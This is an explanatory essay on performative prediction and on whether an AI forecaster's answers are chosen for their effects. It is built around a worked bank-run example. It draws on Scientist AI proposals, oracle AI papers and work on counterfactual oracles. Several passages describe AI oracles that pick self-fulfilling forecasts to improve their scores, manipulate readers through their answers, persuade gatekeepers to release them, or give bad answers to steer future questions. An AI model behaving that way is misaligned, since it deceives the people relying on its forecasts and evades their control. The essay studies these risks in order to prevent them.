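# Outputs chosen for their consequences versus outputs chosen for their accuracy in predictive AI

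## Predictors, scores and forecasts that change what they forecast

A predictor is a system that takes a question and returns a forecast, such as a probability. Examples include weather models, credit-scoring software and language models that estimate the odds of an election result. AI safety researchers are interested in predictors as an alternative to AI agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world. A system that only reports how likely things are would seem to need no goals of its own.

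People read forecasts and act on them, and their actions can change the outcome. A predictor could then score well either by describing the world correctly or by making outcomes that are easy to predict more likely. Researchers who want a predictor without goals want to rule out the second route, so that the effects an answer has once someone reads it play no part in selecting it. We call this property outcome-insensitivity.

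### Loss and scoring

A modern predictor uses a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It is trained on examples whose outcomes are already known. The predictor makes a forecast for an example, and a formula called the loss compares the forecast with the outcome and gives a larger number when the forecast is worse. The training procedure then shifts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many times. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method as a search for the parameters with the lowest expected loss on one given distribution of data. In this formulation, the parameters don't influence the data.

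With some loss functions, a forecaster minimizes her expected loss by reporting a probability she doesn't believe. Suppose she believes that an event has probability 0.30, and the loss is the absolute difference between her forecast p and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Her expected loss is 0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p, or 0.3 + 0.4p. This is lowest at p = 0, so she does best by reporting 0 instead of 0.30.

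A strictly proper scoring rule removes this temptation, because forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting their true probability, provided the report does not affect the event. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared error (p − x)², where p is the reported probability, x is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), and lower is better. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces it to a 1950 paper by Brier. It is still in use, and *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a benchmark of language models as forecasters of real events, ranks the models by their average Brier score.

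Take the same forecaster again. If she reports 0.30, she scores 0.49 when the event happens and 0.09 when it does not, so her expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. A report of 0.20 has an expected score of 0.22, and a report of zero has 0.30. In general, if the event has probability q, then

expected Brier score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when p = q. The second is the randomness of the event itself, which ranges from zero for a certain outcome to 0.25 for a coin toss. *Foresight Arena* (2026), another benchmark for AI forecasters, states the same result, with a unique minimum of q(1 − q) at p = q. As long as q is fixed, the forecaster can affect only the first term, and so has an incentive to forecast honestly.

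### When the forecast has readers

For some events, the forecast does not change q. The sociologist Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, observed that predictions of the return of Halley's comet have no influence on its orbit. He contrasted the comet with the story of the Last National Bank, a flourishing institution in 1932. One Wednesday, days before the local factory workers are usually paid, the bank's president notices a crowd of them at the tellers' windows. A rumour has spread that the bank is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queues alarm more depositors, and the withdrawals ruin a bank that was sound that morning. The bank is fictitious, and the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) describes the story as a parable, but Merton had in mind the hundreds of real banks that failed in the 1930s.

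Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that is *false* at the outset but evokes behaviour that makes it come true. Everyday use of the phrase has dropped the requirement that the prophecy start out false. The prophet can then cite the outcome as proof that he was right, which Merton complained "perpetuates a reign of error". A forecast's score can mislead in the same way. Graded as a forecast of certain failure, the rumour would get a Brier score of zero, the best possible, although the bank would have stood for years without the rumour. In a footnote, Merton named the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that stops it from coming true.

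Forecasts used in hospitals can help cause or prevent the outcomes they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead clinicians to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. The paper contrasts these with models that estimate the chance that a discharged patient will soon return to hospital. A high estimate from one of these models prompts follow-up care, which may keep the patient at home and make the forecast look wrong. Machine-learning researchers call prediction that influences the outcome "performative prediction".

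Economists had worried about the problem well before Merton. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) cites Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would set off activity that changed the outcome it predicted. He concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not make such forecasts possible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which may affect them considerably. They asked when a public prediction could affect events and still come true. They and Herbert Simon, who was studying how election forecasts affect voters, concluded that under mild conditions such a prediction always exists.

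That was a reply to Morgenstern in principle, but in practice the forecaster also has to find the number. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that this requires knowing how people will respond, including how far they will believe the forecast, so a correct public prediction might exist without any forecaster knowing what it is. He also divides the people who respond into "hermits" and "trackers". Hermits do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid the road they think everyone else will take. Trackers do what they expect others to do, and his example of a situation made up entirely of trackers is a bank run.

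Once readers respond, the probability q in the Brier formula depends on the report p, so the forecaster has some control over both terms. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) analyzes how this changes the forecaster's incentive. In the simpler of its two models, the event's probability moves part of the way from its original value toward the forecast. Suppose the original value is 0.30 and the probability moves a quarter of the distance. An honest report of 0.30 leaves the probability unchanged, and the expected Brier score is 0.21, as before. A report of 0.20 lowers the probability to 0.275. The report is now wrong by 0.075, which adds about 0.006 to the expected score, but the event is slightly more predictable, which subtracts about 0.011. The expected score falls to 0.205, so the forecaster scores better with an inaccurate report than with an honest one.

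The gain is tiny here, but it does not depend on using the Brier score. Chan proved that in this model no strictly proper scoring rule makes the original probability the best report, unless that probability is 0, ½ or 1. To discourage misreporting, he added an audit that is more likely to catch the forecaster the further her report is from the original probability. Higher penalties bring the best report closer to the honest one but never make them equal. Chan treats any departure from the original probability as manipulation, but he concedes that this is too simple, because if every available report affects the event, a forecaster cannot avoid influencing the world and must consider which influence is acceptable.

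### The bank example

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) includes the case of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. The example here adds invented numbers to that case.

If nobody reads a forecast, the bank fails with probability 0.30. This is the *unread answer*. If the newspaper publishes the forecast p, the bank fails with probability

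f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8(3p² − 2p³).

The *response function* f takes the published number and returns the probability of failure once depositors have reacted to that number.

| Published forecast p | Probability of failure f(p) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.90 |

On a graph the curve is a stretched S, nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. Depositors react almost identically to forecasts of 2% and 6%, since neither would lead anyone to withdraw their money. Around the middle, each extra percentage point in the forecast adds about 1.2 points to the chance of failure, because every depositor who panics gives the others a reason to panic. The curve flattens near the top because almost everyone who was going to run has already run. It never falls below 0.10, because bad loans can sink a bank even when its depositors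 are calm, and it never rises above 0.90, because the bank might be rescued.

The forecast of 0.3 is correct as long as nobody reads it. If a newspaper prints it on the front page, the probability of failure drops to 0.27, perhaps because some depositors had feared worse than 30%, and the forecast is now slightly too high. If the newspaper had instead printed 0.8 about the same bank with the same loans, the probability would have been 0.82. A "correct" forecast might therefore mean at least two things: the chance of failure if nobody reads the number, or the chance of failure given that everybody has.

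The response function describes what happens when somebody *sets* the published number, which is different from what one learns by *observing* it. Suppose a good predictor has rated a thousand banks and the ratings are locked away unread. About 80% of the banks rated 0.8 will fail, because the predictor gives that rating to banks with bad loans. But if a clerk changed a sound bank's rating from 0.05 to 0.8, that bank would be in no more danger than before, because an unread rating has no effect on the bank.

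The notation do(...) marks the difference. It stands for an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside in a causal model, as opposed to observing its value. For the locked-away ratings, P(failure | rating = 0.8) is about 0.8, while P(failure | do(rating = 0.8)) is just the failure rate of banks in general. For the newspaper,

f(p) = P(failure | do(published forecast = p)),

the probability that the bank fails if someone types p onto the front page, for whatever reason or for none.

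### Oracles

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom define an *oracle*, or Oracle AI, as an AI system that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". *Thinking inside the box* analyses the idea at length, focusing on systems far more intelligent than people. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, explains why the restriction might help.

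Oracles are appealing partly because an AI with no manipulators and no access to a factory has fewer ways to escape. The companion paper also argues that a safe oracle is much easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI. Libertarians, communists and Kantians who each built an autonomous AI would want to give it different values, and they would disagree about whether the others' machines were safe. But they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers questions accurately. Operators can add further precautions, such as resetting the system after every question or checking a random sample of its answers after it has given them.

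The paper judges oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs but still not particularly safe. Its main worry is that an oracle could persuade people to release it. The evidence for this is thin. In five informal trials, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and persuaded the human gatekeeper to release him in three, with ten dollars at stake for the gatekeeper. The paper recommends restricting what the oracle can output, for instance to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", which leaves little room for eloquence. But it warns that an oracle restricted in this way could still manipulate people through the contents of its answers.

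The bank is a clear example of that second danger. The newspaper's predictor has no plan to escape and returns only a number between 0 and 1, but that number can still move the chance of failure anywhere from 10% to 90%. Requiring accuracy doesn't help much. *The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero's proposal for a predictor without goals, gives the example of a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who must forecast how the tournament will go. He could make his forecast accurate by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly.

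Publishing a forecast can be enough to make it come true. Suppose a system gives a bank a 0.8 probability of failing, a newspaper prints the number, and the bank fails. The forecast's Brier score is 0.04, which is very good, but it would be the same whatever led the system to choose 0.8. The score therefore can't be used to tell whether the system chose 0.8 because it was correct or because of what printing it would bring about.

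## What it means for an answer not to depend on its effects

When the newspaper asks its predictor for a number to print about the bank, the correct number depends on how depositors will react to it. If the predictor's answer were not allowed to depend on its effects at all, it could therefore be accurate only by luck. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview of LawZero's proposal, describes a dilemma in which a predictor that ignores the influence of its forecasts risks systematic error, while one that accounts for that influence may have an incentive to pick forecasts that make themselves true.

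A forecaster can sometimes change the question to one whose correct answer doesn't depend on the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a correct forecast is well defined if it is conditional on something that separates it from the outcome. For example, the newspaper could ask for the chance that the bank fails *given* that depositors withdraw a certain sum. If the printed number affects the bank only through withdrawals, that chance is the same whatever the newspaper prints. But the paper also shows that the classical proper scoring rules still fail to elicit correct forecasts in this setting. And a depositor who wants to know whether the bank will fail still has to guess how much the others will withdraw.

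### Three readings of the claim

On the strictest reading, the predictor ignores the effects of its answer altogether. It reports the unread answer, 0.30, however depositors would react to seeing it. This prevents steering, but the forecast is slightly too high once the newspaper prints it, and the error could be much larger for other events.

On a looser reading, the answer can account for its own effects as facts to be predicted, as long as it isn't selected for those effects. The predictor then has to predict the depositors' reaction accurately, just as it has to judge the quality of the bank's loans accurately. Fornasiere and colleagues propose training a predictor only on hypothetical questions of the form "what would be the probability of this event if you were to output q?" For the bank, a good predictor would return 0.27 when q is 0.3 and 0.82 when q is 0.8. *Safety from Honesty in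 a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version, in which the predictor answers questions about do(published forecast = q).

The loosest reading allows selection for effects, provided that the only aim is a better score. Such selection can do harm even though the newspaper wants accuracy. If the newspaper prints a 0.30 chance that the bank fails, the expected Brier score is about 0.20. If it prints 0.85, the bank fails with probability 0.85 and the expected score is about 0.13, which is better. A predictor that exploits its effects in this way would therefore choose 0.85 over 0.30, making the bank likely to fail. Printing 0.15 would score equally well and probably save the bank, but selecting on score alone would not favor it over 0.85.

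So a predictor that exploits its effects has a goal, which is a world that is easy to predict. Its designers may not mind that goal when the question is about one bank. But Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein point out in a post on the AI Alignment Forum that life is chaotic and that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead. The predictor also need not be truthful, because Chan showed that an inaccurate report can score better than an honest one.

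That leaves the looser reading as the best candidate for a predictor that is both accurate and free of goals. It needs careful wording because the answer still depends on its effects in one sense. If depositors became calmer, the correct forecast would change. But the answer must not depend on whether anyone would like the result. Bengio and colleagues require the answers to be unaffected by any utility function (a rule that ranks outcomes by desirability) over their downstream effects. LawZero's broader definition, given in a footnote, says a system "cares" about consequences if they influence its outputs in any way. Taken literally, that definition would count every accurate forecaster of the bank as caring.

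Under the looser reading, accuracy alone also doesn't determine which forecast to print, because forecasts of about 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85 are all correct once printed. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the *scaffold*, ordinary code around the predictor that follows explicit, auditable rules. The rule might be to print the correct forecast with the least risk of harm, which here is 0.15. Fornasiere and colleagues mention a rule that ignores consequences and chooses the forecast that commits least about the future. For the bank, that rule selects 0.5, which still has a large effect, since it makes failure more than three times as likely as printing 0.15 would.

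### What the claim is about

The claim that answers are not selected for their effects can be about a single answer, a trained predictor, a training objective or a whole training process, and it can be true of one of these but false of another.

It is impossible to tell from the number 0.85 alone why a predictor returned it. Knowing whether the answer's effects played a part requires knowing what the predictor would have returned if those effects had been different. A claim about whether one answer depends on its effects therefore relies on a claim about how the predictor behaves across many situations.

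Bengio and colleagues' formal condition requires that relabelling equally likely futures changes nothing. They apply it separately to predictors, objectives and training processes. A predictor that gives the same number to every question satisfies the condition but is useless. A predictor with random initial parameters will almost certainly violate it, because its errors happen to favour some outcomes over others. They therefore impose the condition on the objective and the training process instead of on every predictor produced during training.

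A predictor can be selected for its effects even if its training objective ignores them. Suppose the newspaper trains ten versions of its predictor on old records of banks, with an objective that rewards only fit to those records. It then prints each version's forecasts for a month and keeps the version with the best score. The objective doesn't reward steering, but the final choice favours any version whose forecasts happened to push banks toward predictable outcomes. Bengio and colleagues explicitly rule this out by applying their requirement to the objective, the rule for updating the parameters and the rule for choosing among saved versions.

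A training process that does not reward predictions for their effects could still produce a predictor that steers outcomes by accident. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, because steering toward a difficult outcome takes many coordinated errors and training does not favor them. A process that does reward effects is harmless if the predictions cannot influence what they predict. For example, choosing among versions of a predictor by their live scores would be safe if they only forecast the return of comets.

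### Four properties that are easy to confuse with it

An outcome-insensitive predictor can still do harm. If a coin toss settled the choice between 0.15 and 0.85, and the newspaper printed 0.85, the forecast would probably ruin the bank even though nothing had aimed at that outcome. LawZero says that its training produces "neither sycophant nor schemer", but not a saint either. Its predictor could estimate whether an action violates a moral principle, but would give the principle no weight of its own.

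Bengio and colleagues define honesty as being calibrated, fair and non-strategic, so by their definition a predictor that selects answers for their effects is dishonest. A forecaster who is honest in the ordinary sense says what she believes, but she can still choose her answer for its effects. She could sincerely print either 0.15 or 0.85, because each would be true once printed, and choose 0.85 because she dislikes the bank's owner. A predictor that always returns 0.5 doesn't choose answers for their effects, but its answer isn't an estimate of anything.

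A system that could not represent its own effects could not select for them. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a post by Steve Byrnes, proposes a system whose model of the world contains no concept of "me". It could not recognise even blatant causal connections between its internal processes and the world. One reader agreed that this oracle would probably be safe from problems of agency, but objected that nobody knows how to build it. Such an oracle would also be of little use to LawZero, whose design relies on the predictor to forecast the harm that releasing an answer could do. A system can predict consequences without selecting for them, just as a doctor can know how a diagnosis will affect a patient's mood without letting that change the diagnosis.

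A myopic predictor gives no weight to how an answer affects later ones. A predictor without this property might try to maximise its total accuracy over its lifetime. Hudson and Treutlein note that it would then benefit from a rapid stream of easy questions, and could give a bad answer today to bring them about. Myopia removes that incentive, but it still permits the predictor to influence the event it is forecasting. The gain from printing 0.85 about the bank comes entirely from the score on that one forecast. Fornasiere and colleagues also ask for a myopic training signal, but one that concerns accuracy "given the data at hand". The predictor's answers cannot change that data if the records are fixed before it answers.

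### Consequence-blind and counterfactual oracles

Hudson and Treutlein distinguish which world an oracle describes from whether it takes account of its answer's influence when choosing that answer. A *factual* oracle predicts the real world, while a *counterfactual* oracle predicts a world in which it has no influence, such as one where nobody reads its answer. Either kind of oracle can be *consequence-blind*, meaning that it ignores every link between its choice of answer and the state of the world, or *consequence-aware*, meaning that it does not.

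A factual, consequence-aware oracle predicts what will happen to the bank once the newspaper prints the forecast, and takes that effect into account when choosing the forecast. Hudson and Treutlein want to avoid this combination because the oracle could choose the self-consistent prediction with the least uncertainty. In the bank example, it would choose 0.15 or 0.85 over 0.5.

A factual, consequence-blind oracle has an accurate model of the world, including the machine it runs on, but does not identify that machine as itself. To forecast the bank, it must first forecast what the newspaper's machine will print. That can lead it to model a copy of itself that models another copy, and so on. A chain that started from a printed forecast of 0.4 would move to 0.38, then 0.36, and eventually settle near 0.15, while one that started from 0.6 would settle near 0.85. Hudson and Treutlein suggest cutting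 the chain short by substituting a simpler oracle. If the simpler oracle outputs 0.4, the full oracle answers 0.38 and stops.

The safe version of a counterfactual oracle is consequence-blind. It gives 0.30, the answer that would be accurate if no one read it, regardless of what happens when people do read it.

A counterfactual, consequence-aware oracle is the least intuitive of the four. Hudson and Treutlein compare it to a person whose friends ask who would win a fight between Harry Potter and Superman. She knows the question is about a fictional world and her reply won't affect either character. But her friends are real, and she may pick the answer that will impress them. Likewise, an oracle could answer a question about a bank that nobody has read about, but choose the answer for its effect on actual depositors.

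For this reason, they hold that a counterfactual oracle is safer than a factual one only insofar as it is also consequence-blind. Scoring an oracle only on answers that stayed hidden changes which world it has to describe, but doesn't by itself ensure that it ignores the real world.

Hudson and Treutlein admit that the boundary is blurry. The oracle that answers 0.38 after consulting a simpler oracle could be making an imperfect prediction about the real world or a perfect one about a world where the newspaper uses the simpler oracle. Their scheme also has no separate category for an oracle that predicts the effects of its answer without choosing the answer for those effects, because they describe consequence-aware oracles as optimising toward some objective. Later in the post, they describe something closer to this, an oracle that truthfully reports its estimates. If forecasts of 80% and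 30% are both self-consistent, an oracle that maximises its expected score picks 80%, while the truthful one has no basis for choosing between them without some other tiebreaker.

### Lonely causal decision theory

According to Hudson and Treutlein, consequence-blindness in an oracle is equivalent to following a "lonely causal decision theory". A decision theory is a rule for choosing among actions. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the action whose effects it expects to be best and ignores what the choice merely indicates, such as how copies of the same program will choose elsewhere.

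*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* describes an agent that ignores its influence on other agents' decisions and on its own later ones. The agent has a diagram of causes and effects in which some points represent agents' decisions. Before choosing, it traces every path from its current decision to any of those other decisions and cuts the last link in each. It then calculates as if those decisions responded to a fixed guess about its action instead of to the action itself.

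In the bank example, the forecast affects the chance of failure through the depositors, and the cut removes the link between the forecast and the depositors. Suppose the fixed guess is that the newspaper will print 0.2 or 0.4 with equal probability. The chance of failure is then the average of 0.18 and 0.38, or 0.28, whichever number the predictor considers reporting. Since its report no longer seems to affect the event, a strictly proper scoring rule works as intended and gives 0.28 the best expected score. When the newspaper prints 0.28, the actual chance of failure is about 0.25, so ignoring the forecast's effect on depositors makes the forecast about three percentage points too high.

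The cuts apply only when the agent makes a decision. The rest of the time, it can keep an accurate model in which its actions influence others, so it does not have to be ignorant of consequences to choose without considering them.

The equivalence depends on the doubtful premise that a forecast can affect the world only through other agents. A trading program might read the newspaper's forecast and sell the bank's shares without any person deciding to. If the oracle's diagram represents the program as a mechanism, the link stays in place, and so does the incentive to exploit it. *LCDT* acknowledges that its guarantees disappear if the diagram fails to mark the agents, for example because it represents a person as a mechanism with no part that counts as an agent. Loneliness also has a practical drawback, because a lonely agent could not usefully ask someone to open a door. It would calculate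 that asking makes no difference.

### Hard cases

A thermometer connected to a thermostat affects the temperature it measures. When it reads 17°C, the heating comes on, the room warms, and the reading rises to match. The thermometer is still outcome-insensitive, because no reading is selected for its effect on the heating. Suppose instead that a factory tested thermometer designs with different small faults in hospitals, and kept producing whichever design led nurses to discharge the most patients. Each thermometer would be as simple as before, but the factory would have selected its readings for their effects. A system can therefore lose outcome-insensitivity without containing any plan or model of the world.

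The chess example comes from an earlier paper on Scientist AI, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The paper calls a chess-playing AI goal-directed because the AI prefers winning to losing. It says that a classifier trained with log likelihood, another strictly proper scoring rule, is not goal-directed. The obvious objection is that someone could train a classifier to label chess moves by quality and then play whichever move it rates highest. The classifier would then be a chess player, even though nothing inside it had changed and people had only given its outputs a different name.

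One test is whether the ratings would change if people used them differently. Suppose a teacher wants to give beginners an easy opponent and always plays the move with the *lowest* rating. A classifier trained on a fixed database would return the same ratings as before, and the teacher would lose, whereas a system that chose its outputs in order to win would give the best move the lowest rating. By this test the classifier is outcome-insensitive, and the goal of winning belongs to the classifier and the rule for using it taken together.

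The objection still applies to anyone who infers that a system is safe because one component has no goals. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around their predictor may be an agent even if the predictor is not. The answer also depends on where the labels come from. If "good" means that the move led to victory in games the classifier played, the classifier's outputs affect its training labels, and training selects for outputs that win. If the labels come from another player who secretly wants to lose, the classifier will learn to reproduce that player's bad advice.

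*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that a classifier does have a preference if its designers give one class twice as much weight as another. This seems to confuse a biased answer with one that depends on its effects. With double weight on failures, a predictor that would have given the bank a 0.30 chance of failing reports about 0.46. That number is biased, but the predictor would report it whether or not anyone was going to read it.

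LawZero's footballer, who forecasts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match, may have forecast defeat because he knew he could bring it about. If so, he chose the forecast for the score it would earn as a prediction. Or he may have sincerely expected defeat and only later decided to play badly so as not to be proved wrong. In that case he chose how to play, but not what to forecast, for its effect on his accuracy. Hudson and Treutlein draw this distinction for oracles, between maximising expected accuracy at the time of the forecast and maximising accuracy in hindsight. An oracle could use later answers to make an earlier one come true. If it chooses tomorrow's answer about the bank to vindicate today's, tomorrow's answer is the one that depends on its effects.

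The last case is a forecaster who refuses to answer because the answer would do harm. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor puts the probability at 55%. The scaffold then has the predictor estimate how likely harm is if the user sees that number, compared with if the user sees nothing. The risk comes out at 30%, and the system returns "noprediction". The predictor's 55% would have been the same if a toxicologist with good intentions had asked, but the expected harm decided what the user saw. Bengio and colleagues call this arrangement intentionally consequence-sensitive. They see no conflict with their claim about the predictor, because the safety rule is explicit and sits outside it.

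That defence works for the number the predictor produces, but not for the system's choice to withhold it. Suppose the newspaper's system prints reassuring forecasts and withholds alarming ones. Depositors who notice the pattern will treat a missing forecast as a warning and may run on the bank. Bengio and colleagues measure harm relative to withholding the answer because they assume that withholding is the cautious option. They say that cases where withholding is itself risky need separate analysis.

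## Predictions that make themselves true

A forecaster who wants to be right after publication needs a *self-consistent prediction*, one that is still correct once people have read it. This is also called a fixed point or a self-confirming prediction. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, define it as a forecast that matches what the forecaster believes about the world after making it. In the bank example, it is any p for which f(p) = p.

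The bank has three of these. Setting 0.1 + 0.8(3p² − 2p³) equal to p and rearranging gives

(p − 0.5)(p² − p + 0.125) = 0,

so p is 0.5, about 0.146 or about 0.854. On a graph, these are the points where the S-shaped curve crosses the diagonal line on which the forecast equals the chance of failure.

A self-consistent prediction doesn't have to be self-fulfilling in Merton's sense. A forecast that Halley's comet will return is self-consistent because nobody's reaction affects the comet. When readers have no influence, the response function is flat, and its only fixed point is the forecast that would be correct if nobody read it. The bank example is harder because depositors react strongly enough that any of three different forecasts would come true if they read it.

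### Correcting the forecast again and again

Suppose the newspaper prints the unread answer, 0.30, and then works out that the chance of failure is now 0.273. It prints the new number, depositors react again, and the newspaper corrects itself again. The table shows this process starting from 0.30 and from 0.60.

| Corrections made | Starting from 0.30 | Starting from 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
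| 1 | 0.273 | 0.618 |
| 2 | 0.246 | 0.639 |
| 3 | 0.222 | 0.663 |
| 5 | 0.183 | 0.716 |
| 10 | 0.150 | 0.824 |
| 20 | 0.146 | 0.853 |

The slope of f at p is 4.8p(1 − p), which is 0.6 at both outer fixed points and 1.2 at the middle one. Near a fixed point, each correction multiplies the forecast's distance from that point by roughly the slope. If the newspaper's forecast is one percentage point away from 0.146, it is about 0.6 points away after one correction and 0.36 after two. If it is one point away from 0.5, the distance grows to about 1.2 points and then to 1.44. The outer fixed points therefore attract nearby forecasts, while the middle one repels them. Repeated corrections move any forecast that starts below 0.5 toward 0.146 and any that starts above 0.5 toward 0.854.

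Something similar happens when a company retrains a predictor on outcomes that its earlier predictions influenced. Fybish and Susnjak describe a lender whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The lender charges a higher interest rate, the repayments become harder to afford, and the applicant defaults. If the lender then adds the default to its training data, the next model is more likely to give similar applicants a bad rating.

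Repeated correction can also go on forever without settling. If an event has probability 1 − p when the forecast is p, a forecast of 0.3 makes the probability 0.7, and a forecast of 0.7 makes it 0.3. The forecaster goes back and forth between the two, even though a forecast of 0.5 would have been correct. Palacio-Vera finds the same pattern among "hermits", the contrarians in his model. Their behaviour swings back and forth indefinitely if they revise their expectations by the whole of their last error, but the swings die out if they revise by only part of it.

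### When a self-consistent prediction exists

According to Palacio-Vera, the 1954 proofs by Grunberg and Modigliani and by Simon require the predicted quantity to be bounded and to respond continuously to the forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani's example was a commodity market, where the price depends on what suppliers expect it to be and their expectations depend on a published forecast.

When the forecast is a single probability p, at least one forecast is self-consistent if the resulting true probability, f(p), is a continuous function of p. Because f(p) lies between 0 and 1, the gap f(p) − p is at least zero when p is 0 and at most zero when p is 1. Since the gap is also continuous, it must equal zero for some p in that range, and that forecast matches the true probability it produces.

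With three possible outcomes, a forecast is three probabilities that add up to 1, and the set of all such forecasts forms a triangle. The response function moves each point of the triangle to a point in the same triangle. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that any continuous function of this kind leaves at least one point where it was. The theorem also applies to more than three outcomes.

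The proof doesn't depend on repeated correction reaching a correct forecast. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani reply to Roger Buck, who had read their theorem as saying that a forecaster can catch up with the public as long as the successive corrections converge. They call this an "admittedly tempting mistake". The bank's middle fixed point illustrates their objection, because a forecast of 0.5 would be correct, but repeated correction never reaches it from any other starting forecast.

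The theorem also doesn't determine how many fixed points there are, which depends largely on how strongly people react. Suppose only half of the bank's depositors read the newspaper, so that each forecast moves the chance of failure half as far from 0.30. The slope of the response function then never exceeds 0.6, and only one self-consistent prediction remains, at about 0.273. There can be several only if, over some range of forecasts, raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the probability of the event by more than a point.

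Continuity matters because many institutions act on thresholds. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra attention to students whose predicted probability falls below a fixed level. Similarly, a regulator might rescue any bank whose published chance of failure is at least one half. If the bank fails with probability 0.9 without a rescue and 0.1 with one, no forecast is correct. Any forecast below one half is too low, and any forecast of one half or more is too high. The least inaccurate forecast, one half, is still off by 0.4.

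Perdomo shows that a forecaster can get around such jumps by choosing at random. The newspaper could toss a coin and print either 0.499 or 0.5. The regulator would then step in half the time, so the bank would fail half the time, almost exactly matching the average forecast. The forecasts would also pass any check that changes smoothly with the printed number, because such a check barely changes between 0.499 and 0.5. But a depositor who reads 0.499 has money in a bank that will fail with probability 0.9. In a similar construction, Perdomo finds that forecasts can pass these checks while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

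His main result shows how to find such forecasts, a question the proofs of 1954 left open. The forecaster does not need to know the response function, only to publish many forecasts and observe the outcomes. In one version, an algorithm adds up the errors of past forecasts, giving more weight to those made in similar cases and with similar numbers. It then publishes a number for which this sum is zero, meaning that similar forecasts have been neither too high nor too low on average. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. This largely answers the objection that a correct public forecast might exist without anyone being able to find it, at least for schools and hospitals, which see thousands of similar cases. It is less useful to a newspaper forecasting a single possible run on one bank.

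A correct prediction is also less certain to exist in richer economic models. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to an economy with many markets and uncertainty. He found that even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

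### Choosing between correct forecasts

At a fixed point, the forecast matches the event's true probability, so its expected Brier score is only the randomness of the event, p(1 − p). This is 0.125 at both 0.146 and 0.854, although the bank will probably survive after the first forecast and fail after the second. Choosing between them therefore requires a criterion other than accuracy.

*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (Abram Demski, 2019) opens with the problem of self-fulfilling predictions. In the story, a start-up is building a machine that will predict everything for everyone. An intern points out that the machine will often have several valid predictions, each leading to a different future, and will need some way to pick one. The founder suggests picking at random. The intern is appalled, since the choice might determine whether nations rise or fall, and wants to teach the machine human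 values. The founder refuses because nobody would trust a predictor designed to steer the future, however honest its answers were.

The founder's coin toss involves no preference about the bank, but it is a poor way to treat the depositors. If the newspaper tosses a coin to decide whether to print 0.146 or 0.854, the bank's overall chance of failure is 0.5, compared with 0.30 if the newspaper had printed nothing.

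The newspaper could instead start with the unread answer and correct it until it stops changing. For this bank, that gives 0.146. For a second bank with the same response function and an unread answer of 0.55, it gives 0.854, and printing that number would raise the bank's chance of failure by about 30 points. The procedure can therefore make failure more likely, even though it starts from how things would have gone without a forecast. Whoever chooses the starting number also has a lot of power. Someone who wants the bank to fail can start from 0.51 instead of 0.49, and honest corrections will then raise the forecast to 0.854.

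A predictor that picks the fixed point with the lowest uncertainty selects the more predictable outcome. In the bank example, the upper and lower fixed points tie, but a small change in the facts breaks the tie. Suppose a rescue becomes slightly less likely, so that the chance of failure after a total panic is 0.91 instead of 0.90. The upper fixed point moves to about 0.875 and its expected Brier score improves to 0.109, while the lower one scores 0.126. The predictor now issues the alarming forecast, although nobody instructed it to prefer failed banks and the comparison takes no account of depositors' interests.

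The rule of committing least about the future, which selects 0.5, also expresses a preference, although it looks more neutral. It does not favour survival or failure as such, but it compares the futures that different forecasts would bring about and picks the most uncertain one. Spreading probability evenly can be a modest way to admit ignorance when the forecaster cannot affect the event, but when the forecast helps to cause the event, the same choice creates the uncertainty it reports. The choice is also fragile if the newspaper publishes updates, because 0.5 is the repelling fixed point.

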